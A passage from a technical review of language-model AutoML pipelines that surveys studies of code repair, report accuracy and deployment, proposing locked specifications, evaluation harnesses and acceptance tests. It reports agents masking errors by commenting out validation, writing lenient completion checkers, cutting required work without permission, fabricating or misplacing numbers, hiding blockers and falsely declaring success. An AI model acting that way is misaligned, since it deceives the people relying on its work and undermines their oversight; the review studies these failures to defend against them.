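Gu, Yu and Wen also tested whole runs of SAGE-Loop. It finished all five runs on each of seven datasets, but fewer on several of them when correction was switched off. However, a run still counts as complete if the system recovers by replacing a failed model with a different one. Replacing the model is reasonable if the user doesn't mind which kind they get, but it is a silent substitution if they asked for a particular kind.

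Le, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced iML in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Code-Guided, Modular, and Verifiable Automated Machine Learning* and tested it on MLE-bench tasks with a limit of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds of debugging. Without debugging, 40% of submissions were valid and 25% beat the median human entrant. One round raised those figures to 60% and 45%. With ten rounds, 80% beat the median, so at least 80% were valid. Allowing twenty rounds took 13% longer and added no valid submissions or medals.

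iML's repair is more targeted than the basic loop. When a run fails, an error analyser compares the data with the interface contract to determine whether the preprocessing code or the modelling code is at fault. The repair can then leave the other part alone.

This experiment also measured only whether the code ran and how well it scored. The large rise in the share that beat the median suggests that most repairs did not ruin the models. It is weaker evidence that the repairs respected the constraints, since breaking a rule like the ban on using postcode can improve the score.

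### Systems that discard or penalise failed code

Some systems rely less on repair. Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *NNGPT*, describe a system that generates neural networks, mainly for computer vision, as follows:

1. A language model receives the task and the code of several existing networks, and writes a new network with its preprocessing code and training settings.
2. A program checks the output against a schema. It corrects minor problems itself, and asks the language model for one new version if the structure is wrong.
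3. Another check discards networks that differ from earlier ones only in spacing.
4. The system trains the network and records its code, settings and results in a database.
5. The language model learns from these records, so that later networks are more likely to work.

Allowing only one new version at the schema check limits the chance of a series of damaging repairs there. The automatic corrections carry some risk because a program that fills in a missing setting may be choosing something the user cared about.

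The checks and rewards that Kochnev and colleagues describe cover execution and accuracy. The system collects reusable blocks of network code from existing repositories, and 941 of 1,289 blocks passed a test that parsed, compiled and imported them. In one form of training, the language model's reward combines valid syntax, successful execution and validation accuracy. None of these checks or rewards depends on the user's request, so a network that scored well by violating a constraint would still receive the full reward. The language model could then learn to ignore similar constraints.

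Evolutionary systems give a pipeline that crashes the worst possible score. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, LACE. It starts with four pipelines and produces twelve new ones in each of eight generations. For each new pipeline, a language model receives the code of a randomly chosen parent, the parent's score or error, and an instruction to vary the code. LACE then keeps the best four pipelines, old or new. If a pipeline crashes or runs out of time, LACE gives it the worst score and records the first error and the line where it occurred.

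Broken pipelines therefore drop out once there are enough working ones. On 68 classification tasks, the first pipeline worked in 38% to 80% of runs, depending on the language model, but every final pipeline worked. The final pipelines also beat the first working ones on held-out data in 190 of 193 comparisons, by a median of three percentage points.

Unlike the other studies of repair, Kitharidis and colleagues checked the finished programs against written rules. The rules in their prompt included a limit of three models per pipeline and a ban on internal cross-validation, but the system didn't enforce them. The researchers ran automatic detectors on all 1,020 final programs, read every flagged program, and confirmed 22 violations, or about 2%. Thirteen programs combined four models, five used a form of internal cross-validation, and four refitted their preprocessing while making predictions.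 In the telecom service, refitting during prediction could make one customer's prediction depend on which other customers were in the same batch.

A violation rate of 2% is low, but the detectors may have missed some cases, and they checked general coding rules rather than a user's conditions. LACE withholds column names and the meaning of the target from the language model, so a user couldn't ask the model to leave out postcode. The search also didn't penalize pipelines for breaking a rule. A system like this could give the worst score to any pipeline that fails a specification check, as it does for pipelines that crash.

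### Following a wrong diagnosis

A repair also depends on a correct diagnosis, and in a system with several agents, the diagnosis may come from a different language model than the one editing the code. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a wrong diagnosis in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*. They gave five models 538 short Python programs with known bugs, along with an instruction about what to fix. One version of the instruction identified the real bug, and another stated confidently that the bug was in a different part of the code.

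One program crashed because a function name was misspelt. A model was given an instruction that wrongly identified the code for turning right as the cause, so it rewrote that code and left the misspelling in place. The table shows how often the repaired programs passed all their tests.

| Model | Passed with the right instruction | Passed with the wrong instruction | Programs that passed only with the right one |
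|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 175 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% | 147 |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% | 187 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% | 118 |

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether the wrong instruction identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it did not, but they often followed the instruction when asked for a repair. A repair prompt should therefore have the model judge whether the diagnosis is correct before it writes new code, although the study didn't test whether this would help.

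The table probably overstates the harm from wrong instructions, because the right instructions drew on the correct solution and so gave the models extra help. Comparing the wrong instruction with no instruction is fairer. By that measure, the harm was clearest in Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, the three models with downloadable weights.

Jaiswal and colleagues then continued with the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse. In each of up to five rounds, they gave the models a new wrong instruction and an example of a failing test. The models were no more likely to produce a working program in later rounds than in the first. The models then had up to five rounds to repair the programs without instructions, but most of the programs still failed.

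The paper calls this damage irrecoverable, which is too strong. It counted any program that still failed a test after the last round, even if the program was no worse than the original. It also counted cases where a model used up its output limit before producing any code. These were programs the models had already failed to fix, so they were probably harder than average.

The models worked with little or no extended reasoning, and newer ones may follow wrong instructions less often. But the experiment had failing tests to show that the repair was wrong. The telecom pipeline lacks this advantage, because no ordinary test fails if a repair removes the ban on postcode.

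### What users of coding assistants report

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* draws its evidence from everyday use, starting with 16,586 GitHub issues that users had posted about 13 AI coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. An incident could belong to several of the study's 33 categories.

Violations of explicit constraints or instructions were the most common category, with 221 incidents (40.4%). Of these, 125 happened while the assistant was fixing a bug. Only 13 incidents (2.4%) involved "evasive repair", in which the assistant hides an error or failing test without correcting the underlying bug. In one, the assistant responded to a data type mismatch by commenting out the validation code and leaving notes to finish the work later.

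The researchers attributed 122 incidents (22.3%) to the assistant pursuing a visible sign of success, such as code that compiles, at the expense of the actual goal. This problem is broader than evasive repair, and a loop that stops when the error disappears creates the same incentive.

These percentages describe reported failures, so they don't measure how often assistants fail. They probably understate evasive repair, because users can report only what they notice, and a masked error is hard to notice. Most of the reports date from 2025 and concern a few popular tools. None of the categories is specific to machine learning.

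### A safer repair loop

A loop that protects the request needs a few more rules than the basic version:

1. Fix the specification before the first repair, and keep it and its checks where the language model can't edit them.
2. Send the specification with every error message.
3. After each change, rerun every specification check, including those for parts of the code that did not crash.
4. Compare the changed code with the original version.
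5. Reject any fallback that the specification does not permit.
6. Limit the number of rounds.
7. If the code still fails, deliver an explanation of the failure and no model.

Before repair begins, the system should match the specification's terms to the actual table, ask the manager if a name is unclear, and then lock the specification. Otherwise, the bad repair shown earlier would pass a check for an input named "postcode", because the column is named "post_code". The minimum recall should also be locked, since changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 in an editable settings file would make a failed check pass.

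Most of the checks are quick enough to rerun after every repair. They include tracing the input columns to their sources, comparing the dates of the training and test rows, and recalculating recall from the validation predictions. Only the test on isolated data should wait until the repairs are finished.

Comparing the repaired code with the original, not just the previous round, reveals small changes that add up. A program can flag deleted lines that enforce part of the specification, new code that ignores an exception, a different type of model, or random numbers in place of a file. It shouldn't reject all of these changes automatically, because a correct repair can also change a line that enforces the specification. For example, if a repair corrects "postcode" to "post_code", the checks on the input columns can confirm the change.

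*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* recommends similar controls, including making comparisons before editing critical files, saving versions to return to, and halting safely when verification fails. The study based these recommendations on the incidents but did not test them.

Some fallbacks are useful. If a large model runs out of memory, the manager may accept a smaller one that still meets the recall and response-time conditions. The specification can list that option, and the code can record when it uses the smaller model. The specification should never allow invented data, constant predictions or skipped exclusions as fallbacks. Code that catches any other exception should record it and then let the run stop.

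The evidence on how many rounds to allow is mixed. iML kept improving up to ten rounds. When Jaiswal and colleagues let models repair the original programs without instructions, most of the successes came in the first two of five rounds. The tasks may explain the difference, because a whole pipeline can have several unrelated faults, while each program in the Jaiswal study was short. A reasonable compromise would be two attempts at any one error and ten rounds in total. After two failed attempts, the system could start again from the specification, which worked better than repair in the SAGE-Loop experiments. None of these studies tested the complete set of rules.

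When the loop stops without a fix, the manager should get a message that someone can act on, such as "Training stopped because the table has no 'postcode' column to exclude. Did you mean 'post_code', the closest match?"

### The cost of abandoned runs

Stopping early abandons some runs that more repair would have fixed. In the iML experiment, a limit of one round instead of ten would have lowered the rate of valid submissions by at least 20 percentage points, or about four of the 20 tasks. Lowering the limit from twenty to ten would not have changed the rate.

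Whether another round is worthwhile depends on what it is likely to produce. Ignoring the cost of computing, the system should continue if

g × V > b × H

Here g is the chance that the round produces a model that meets the request, and V is the value of having that model instead of a stated failure. b is the chance that the round produces a wrong model that passes every check, and H is the harm from using that model. If g is 10% and b is 2%, another round is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than five times the value. Later rounds tend to have a smaller g, so they are harder to justify.

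Studies of repair give some idea of g, but none measured b. Better checks reduce b, which makes longer repair safer. V may also be smaller than it seems. If the manager can answer the question about the column name in a minute, the company loses little by stopping to ask.

Stricter rules will also stop some runs whose code was correct. For example, a legitimate exception handler may look like an evasive repair, and someone then has to review it. The system would also look worse on benchmarks such as MLE-bench, which give no credit for a well-explained failure but can count a poor model as a valid submission. Developers who tune a repair loop to such a benchmark therefore have a reason to keep it running until it produces a file.

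## Checking the reported results against the run

Once the training code works, the language model writes the report that the telecom manager will rely on. That report can be wrong even if every earlier step went well.

### How a report comes to describe things that never happened

A language model writes a report from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the request, the plan, some of the code and whatever output the system has passed along. A long run produces more output than fits, so many systems shorten the older parts. If a system cuts the line with the test result, the context still contains the plan to measure recall and the manager's target of 80%. The model can then write "recall is 0.84", which fits the plan and the target, without a measurement to support it.

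A report can also list a failed step as completed in much the same way. Suppose the plan is to train the model five times and average the results, but two of the runs run out of memory. If the report is written from the plan instead of the log, it will describe an average over five runs when only three finished.

A repair that replaces a missing file with invented data can lead to the most convincing false reports. The code needs a rule for which of the invented customers leave, perhaps those with high monthly charges. The model learns that rule and finds 97% of the leavers. The report then presents the score as confirmation that high charges drive cancellations, when it only shows that the model recovered the rule in the generated code. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists circular validation among the ways an agent can raise a score without doing the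 science.

The same sentence in a report can therefore be wrong for quite different reasons:

| What happened in the run | What is wrong with "recall is 0.84" | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation crashed | Nobody measured it | The log has no such result |
| Recall was 0.84 on the validation month and 0.78 on the test month | It is a real number from the wrong measurement | Comparing the sentence with the exact log entry |
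| The test used invented customers | It is a correct measurement on the wrong data | Comparing the test data with the manager's file |
| The target column records last year's cancellations | It is a correct answer to the wrong question | Comparing the specification with the request |

Only the number that nobody measured is a fabricated score. Better record-keeping can expose that score, the misplaced number and the invented customers, but it can't expose the wrong target, because the log and the report would match.

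### How often research agents misreport their work

The published rates come from research agents, which run experiments and write them up as papers. *MLR-Bench* (May 2025) tested six language models and a coding agent on 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine learning conferences. The models produced coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but the coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of cases. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than invention, so it doesn't measure invention alone. Every model in the benchmark is now more than eighteen months old.

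*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups. The agents received the conditions in advance, including a rule that every number in their papers must trace to a log entry. They had no time limit, and when an agent stopped, the software could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra then examined each paper, along with its code and logs, four times, and the majority verdict counted.

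Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Many had more than one kind of defect:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the baseline method | 15 |
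| Values typed into the code appear as computed results | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra passed with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, passed with none.

An agent's own completeness check can produce a false claim. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the same script. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. A checker that took its list from the original plan would have found the missing runs.

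Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs by hand and found lenient self-checking of this sort in 58. In 34, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but, instead of fixing it, either wrote it down, which at least informs the reader, or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, the agent reduced the required work without permission.

The failure rate depends heavily on how strict the test was, since a paper failed if it missed any one of roughly 18 criteria. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the judge's verdicts and counted 469 failures among 2,376 criteria, or about one in five. They also had a second judge, running on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6, so the figure of 114 would probably have been lower with a different judge. Both judges found the fewest defects in papers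 by OpenAI's models, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra came first only because it was grading its own work.

### Most unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place

To test whether the agents had made up the "numbers that contradict the evidence", Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. After they excluded experimental settings and other numbers that weren't results, 211 remained, of which 158 had the right source and 53 did not.

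Of the 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files as a different result. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another credited the proposed method with the baseline's score. A third reported that its method multiplied a certain cost by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken. The remaining six had no source in the files, but some were quotations from earlier literature, and others looked like calculations the agent had never saved. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values reported as the wrong result.

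Two members of the research team labelled the numbers, and the sample is small. Still, the result rules out the most obvious automatic check, searching the files for the reported value, because that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the sample.

### How far these findings carry over to AutoML

None of these studies tested an AutoML pipeline. AutoML reports should go wrong in much the same ways, because in both settings a language model summarises a long run from a plan and incomplete output. The error rates may differ, though. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could check automatically contained an average of 147 numbers each, while the telecom manager's report might contain five, which leaves fewer chances for error. An AutoML system also usually works towards one metric, so ordinary code can produce the figure that matters most.

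In other respects the manager is worse off than the research agents, which had written instructions to make every number traceable and an independent judge who could open their files. A typical AutoML request comes with no such instructions or judge.

Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn largely from published science. Thirty of the tasks set an explicit numerical goal, as an AutoML request does, so this part of the study may be the closest match. The other 70 were open-ended. The researchers identified 45 patterns of failure in the 800 runs, and these recurred across all eight combinations. They traced the patterns to a common weakness in the agents, which did not check what they had produced against what they had found, or revise it when the two disagreed.

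The share of papers that passed in *Into the Unknown* ranged from none to almost three quarters, depending on the model. Running time seems to matter much less than the choice of model. Papers that passed came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours compared with 9.2 for those that failed, but the link disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for each run's agent and task.

### Obstacles that the report leaves out

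A report can also mislead by omission. If the file of complaint letters wouldn't open and the pipeline continued without it, every figure in the report may be correct, but the manager will assume that the model uses the letters.

Current models still do this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) described two new models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but the omission would misinform the manager equally whether or not anything like intent was behind it.

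OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Those instructions may not come with the models, so an AutoML developer who uses the same models in other software would need to write and test similar ones. Because the instructions don't prevent every omission, ordinary code should also record every file that failed to open and every step that stopped early, then print that list at the top of the report.

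### What running the code adds to reading

A reviewer who reads only the report can't find most of these errors, because a false report can be internally consistent. Fei and colleagues compared two automated reviewers with human experts on 50 runs. One, a language model that received the transcript of the run and gave its verdict in a single call, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had found. The other, an agent that could open the code, logs and data files and run code, found 80.7%. The agent also worked through a detailed checklist, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

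Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, separated the value of execution more directly. Their system checks scientific papers claim by claim. It compares each claim with the literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments, and where it can, it runs the authors' code. A result from such a run counts as evidence only if it matches the claim in three respects:

(data, metric, model) of the run = (data, metric, model) of the claim

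The split counts as part of the data, so a score on validation data can't support a claim about test data. If the code crashes, the system has up to three rounds to fix things like file paths and missing packages, but it isn't allowed to change the model, the data or the evaluation. Each claim ends up as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

The researchers then switched off parts of the system. They measured false support (the share of flawed or questionable claims that the system accepted) and coverage (the share of sound claims that it accepted).

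| Version | Papers | False support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system, papers with code | 28 | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| No execution | 28 | 8.0% | 76.8% |
| Complete system, all papers | 300 | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| No check of experimental design | 300 | 12.7% | 80.2% |
| A language model applies the final rules | 300 | 12.4% | 80.9% |

Execution helped only slightly on both measures, and with 28 papers the difference could be chance. It likely helped so little because it often produced nothing usable. Data or model files were missing, or the software wouldn't install. Even after repairs, only 14 of the 28 papers had an experiment that finished, and only 8 yielded valid evidence for a claim. An AutoML system should do considerably better, because it already has the data, the trained model and a working installation.

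When execution worked, it could expose errors that reading would probably miss. One paper claimed that its system generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. Yue and colleagues ran it on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the image generator received identical descriptions, so the instruction had made no difference. A language model that judged the paper in a single call had accepted the claim. A similar test for the telecom model would be to alter a customer's contract details and check whether the prediction ever changes.

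In the complete system, a language model judges each piece of evidence, and a program then applies fixed rules to turn those judgements into a verdict. When a language model received the same evidence and rules and issued the verdict itself, false support almost doubled (last row of the table).

### Reconciling a report with its log

Here is a log from the telecom pipeline, with a label for each entry:

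```
E1  09:02  data loaded        customers.csv
E2  09:05  input columns      plan_type, months, monthly_charge
E3  09:40  training           3 of 5 runs finished, 2 out of memory
E4  09:44  validation, May    recall 0.84
E5  09:52  test, June         recall 0.78 (390 of 500 leavers)
E6  09:52  test, June         precision 0.33 (390 of 1,185 flags)
E7  09:55  response time      failed, web service did not start
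```

The language model writes: "We averaged five training runs. Recall on the June test month is 0.84 and precision is 0.33. The model answers in 40 milliseconds and does not use postcode."

| Statement | Evidence | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five runs | E3 shows three | "Three of five planned runs finished" |
| June recall of 0.84 | E4 has 0.84, but for May; E5 has 0.78 for June | "Recall 0.78, below the required 0.80" |
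| Precision of 0.33 | E6 agrees | No change |
| Answers in 40 milliseconds | E7 shows that the measurement failed | "Response time: not measured" |
| Does not use postcode | E2 lists no such column | No change |

In the original report, the model meets every condition mentioned. The corrected report shows that its recall is below the required 80% and does not establish whether it meets the response time condition. With only 500 leavers, the recall shortfall is within the margin of error, so the model might still reach 80% over a longer period. The manager now knows about the shortfall and can decide whether to accept it.

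A person can reconcile five sentences in a few minutes. For longer reports, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does it without a language model. For each number, the program finds every log entry whose value agrees after rounding. It then scores how well the words around the entry match the words around the number:

score = shared words / (√words in either × √words in the claim)

The claim about June has four relevant words: recall, June, test and month. Entry E4 has three: validation, May and recall. They share only "recall" out of six distinct words, so the score is 1 / (√6 × √4), or about 0.20. The program's threshold is 0.12, so the wrong entry passes.

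A second test guards against coincidence. The program replaces 0.84 with ten nearby decoys, from 0.74 to 0.94 in steps of 0.02, excluding 0.84, and scores each the same way. It certifies a number only if it scores higher than all ten decoys. One of the decoys is 0.78, which matches E5 and scores 0.75, so the program correctly does not certify 0.84. This outcome is luck, because if June's recall had been 0.79, no decoy would have matched it and the program would have certified the false statement.

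Such accidents seem to be uncommon. Of the 85 numbers that the program certified in the labelled sample, 78 had the right source. However, after adjustment for sampling, the program certified only about a third of the numbers it should have. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not enough to conclude that someone invented it.

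The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Of the numbers not used in tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, correctly in 51 cases.

### Keeping the language model away from the numbers

Matching words is necessary only because the agents typed the numbers into their papers without recording where they came from. An AutoML developer controls the whole pipeline and can keep that link from the start. The central part is an evaluation harness, a fixed program that tests the trained model and that the language model can't edit. The procedure could run like this:

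1. The harness lists every result that the specification requires, such as recall and response time.
2. It records the name of each data file, the time, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Almost any change to the file gives a different hash.
3. After training, it records the hash of the finished model, runs the model on the test customers and saves one prediction per customer.
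4. A separate process calculates recall from the saved predictions and the company's cancellation records. It writes the result to the log with a label, the time, and the hashes of the model and the test data.
5. A template copies each result into the report together with its label.
6. If a required result has no log entry, its place in the report stays blank and the template prints the reason.

The language model can still explain the results in words, but a program rejects any figure in its text that doesn't have a label. The program should also reject phrases such as "all tests passed", or replace them with a count from the log. It can't catch every way to phrase a false claim, so the explanation should stay short and sit below the figures.

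If the pipeline replaces the manager's file with invented customers, the hash of the training data no longer matches the hash of the upload. Legitimate cleaning also changes the hash, so the harness has to log each cleaned file with the source file and code that produced it. Times and model hashes show which scores are out of date. If a repair at 10:30 changes the model, the recall measured at 09:52 applies only to the earlier model, and the harness has to measure recall again.

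The harness must write these records itself. Lee and colleagues required their agents to supply items such as training logs and a plan written before the evaluation, but 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. For a similar reason, the list of required results must come from the specification, as the checker that counted 41 of 41 runs shows.

The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a harness for each kind of task. A system that accepts any request will be asked for some metrics that its harness can't calculate. For those metrics, the report should either clearly mark the language model's own figure as unconfirmed or leave it out.

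Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files, instead of retyping them, would remove most of the misplaced numbers they found, but they did not test this. Templates can also introduce errors. If a developer connects the "test recall" field to the validation entry, every report will present validation recall as test recall, with a valid label beside it. Running the harness on a small set of predictions with hand-calculated recall can catch this, if the validation and test data are chosen so that their scores differ.

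## Converting and deploying the model

By this point the telecom manager may have a sound model and an accurate report on it. But the manager asked for a web service, and the model is still a file on the machine that trained it.

The pipeline first converts the model into a common format, such as ONNX, that other software can run. If the model is too large or slow, the pipeline may also compress it, usually by quantization, which stores each number less precisely (in 8 bits instead of 32, for example). It then writes a program that prepares incoming records, calls the model and turns the output into an answer, and installs that program on a server or a device. For servers, *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026) recommends a container, which packages the model with the software it depends on. For small devices, *Edge AI and TinyML for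 Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) lists extra steps: compiling for the specific chip, allocating memory and taking measurements on the device itself.

Conversion, compilation and installation can each succeed while the model's predictions are wrong, because none of these steps checks the predictions. The converter only has to write a valid file, the compiler only checks that the code follows the rules of the programming language, and the installation only has to produce a program that starts. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined failures in two tools that convert models to ONNX and found that 56% were crashes, while in 33% the tool produced an incorrect model. These tools are conventional software, so a pipeline can deliver an incorrect model at this stage even if its language model makes no mistake.

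### The Embedded ML Autopilot study

Morabito and Wu studied these steps with the Embedded ML Autopilot, a system that takes a dataset and produces code for a microcontroller, the small computer inside a sensor or appliance. *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* (Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) describes how the system sends the language model a prepared prompt for each stage, runs the code that comes back, and uses any errors to adjust the next prompt.

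The test case was an Arduino program that reads a colour sensor and uses a trained model to classify what the sensor detects. An attempt succeeded only if the program compiled, ran without errors and worked as intended, including reading the sensor and running the model. Morabito and Wu judged the third condition by comparing the programs with an official Arduino example.

GPT-4o usually succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at preparing the data and converting the model. Generating the device program was much harder, with success rates often below 40% across models and settings. Models with downloadable weights did worse at this step. Phi-4 would have looked excellent if only conversion had been measured, because it converted the model in 97% of attempts, but it produced a working device program in only 3%. Codestral, the best of the group, produced one in about 11%.

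The layout of the prompt also mattered. The researchers gave the same instructions in three forms, using JSON and Markdown, a simple way of formatting text:

| Layout of the prompt | Working device programs |
|---|---|
| Everything in JSON | 25% |
| Task outside the JSON, specification and guidelines inside it | 30% |
| Guidelines moved out of the JSON into a separate Markdown block | 15% |

With 100 attempts per layout, the difference between success rates of 25% and 30% could easily be chance, but the difference between 30% and 15% probably is not. A developer who tidies up a prompt template might therefore halve the success rate without changing any instructions, so a new layout needs the same tests as new code.

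Morabito and Wu then sorted the errors from more than 200 failed attempts per language model into five groups:

| Where the attempt failed | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and prompt | No valid specification after five attempts |
| Running the language model | The software hosting the model refused the connection |
| Code generation | A stray formatting mark in the program |
| Libraries | A call to a function that the library does not have |
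| Device and its machine learning library | Code written for the full TensorFlow library, which microcontrollers cannot run |

Failed code generation and syntax errors were the most common problems. The researchers say some categories include code that compiles and breaks later, but all their published examples are error messages. A taxonomy based on logs will tend to undercount failures that aren't logged.

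### Two silent failures, step by step

In one case, the language model wrote an Arduino program with a valid structure and the right library headers, and it compiled. On the board, the program called a routine for the colour sensor but never ran the trained model, because the code for doing so was missing.

The program passed the checks on structure and compilation even though it contained no call to the model. A trace, which records the functions a program calls while it runs, would have revealed this. So would a test with two objects that the model puts in different classes.

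The other failure happened during data preparation. A script loaded and analysed the dataset, printed a success message and returned JSON giving the location of a new file, but it had never saved the file. The pipeline accepted the message and the JSON and started the next step, which failed when it tried to load the file.

Here the check on the script's success report passed, but a check that the file existed would have failed. This error stayed hidden for only one step. If the folder had contained an older file with the same name, the next step would have loaded it, and the telecom model might have learned from May's customers instead of June's. The file check should therefore also confirm that the script wrote the file during the current run and that the contents satisfy the interface contract.

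### Newer models on devices

The language models in that study date from about 2024, and newer ones write much better device code. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 598 programming tasks for small boards with sensors, buttons and displays. The tasks did not involve trained prediction models. When the agents had only a compiler for feedback, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of the compiled programs failed hidden tests of their behavior.

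Letting the agents run their programs and read the text output barely helped, fixing 7.1% of the attempts and breaking 6.1%. One program was supposed to measure ultraviolet light but put the sensor in the wrong mode, so it always printed zero. Zero is also the normal reading indoors, so the agent saw nothing wrong. The error became obvious when the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the program still printed zero. With control over the inputs, the agents passed 89.1% of attempts overall, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2%.

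The agents still missed errors they could have found. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 of the remaining failures. In 43% of them, the agent's own test output already showed the bug, and in 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs.

Incomplete tests cause the same problem in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026). One task is to switch a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30, switch it off when the level rises above 80, and leave it as it is in between. An agent that tests only a low level and a high level can approve a program that gets the middle range wrong. When agents had to rely on their own tests, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs and GPT-5.4 mini passed 8.

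*From PyTorch to the NPU* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that converted two vision models to run on specialised chips. In one run, the agent reported success and the converted model produced results, but a hardware monitor showed that the chip had been idle the whole time. In another, an agent tested its work on images it had generated instead of the ones supplied.

Detailed instructions and a check after each stage seemed to help. With them, agents completed all eight conversions, although one was only a partial success. Without them, agents succeeded in five of eight attempts according to the individual results, but three of five according to the paper's summary. Either way, there were too few attempts to measure the benefit, and even agents with the instructions sometimes skipped a required step.

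### Newer models on servers

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, tested seven models on 136 server deployment tasks, which is closer to what the telecom manager needs. The benchmark takes only the files an agent submits, rebuilds the service from them in a clean environment and applies four kinds of check. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 75.0% of the tasks. The 952 attempts ended as follows:

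| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The service could not be built | 52 |
| It did not start properly or stay ready | 110 |
| It ran but behaved incorrectly | 97 |
| It behaved correctly but broke a stated requirement | 54 |
| It passed every check | 639 |

A pipeline that stopped checking once the service was ready would have accepted 790 deployments, of which 151 (19%) were faulty. The 54 that broke a stated requirement are most like a telecom service that predicts well but uses postcode. Readiness can also be a weak signal. Servers often run health checks on a program at regular intervals, and Ding and colleagues showed that a meaningless check was enough to pass the readiness stage. For the telecom service, the health check should run a real prediction for a known customer.

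Installing unfamiliar research software proved harder. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 such tasks on fresh Linux machines, and their success rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%. Of the 173 runs that showed no general error, such as a crash or missing package, 99 failed a test specific to the task. In 60 of the failed runs, the agent had stopped by itself and reported success.

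One of those agents had installed the library for a new training method, tested it on a toy model and declared the job finished. The actual experiment needed other software that the agent had not installed. Wang and colleagues found that agents often test something easier than what the task requires. The acceptance test for a deployment should therefore come from the specification rather than from the agent that did the work.

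### An acceptance procedure for the cancellation service

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for a service like the telecom manager's, but their failures suggest what one should include:

1. Install the submitted files on a clean machine. Check that the model file exists, matches the recorded hash and loads.
2. Send known customer records to the service. Check that it reproduces the training environment's predictions within a set tolerance.
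3. Check the trace for a call to the model behind every prediction.
4. Measure response times under realistic load, and apply the 50-millisecond limit to the slowest responses.
5. Run the service beside the old process before anyone acts on its predictions.

After any repair, the procedure starts again from the first step.

The comparison in step 2 is called a prediction-parity test. It should use raw records in the form the company's systems will send them, because the service has its own code for preparing data. If that code fills in a missing charge with 0 where the training code used the average, the predictions can be wrong even if the model file is correct.

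The test should also compare estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. If a model flags 1,200 of 10,000 customers, a service that never runs the model and always answers "no" agrees with it on 88% of them. In a test of ten customers chosen at random, that service would match all ten flags 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). Running all 10,000 test customers through the service takes little time and makes a chance match much less likely.

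The trace covers cases that the parity test can't, such as a service that passes by looking up stored predictions for the test customers. But the trace can't show that the service used the model's result, so both tests are necessary. Like the evaluation harness's log, the trace should not come from the generated code.

### Comparing predictions before and after compression

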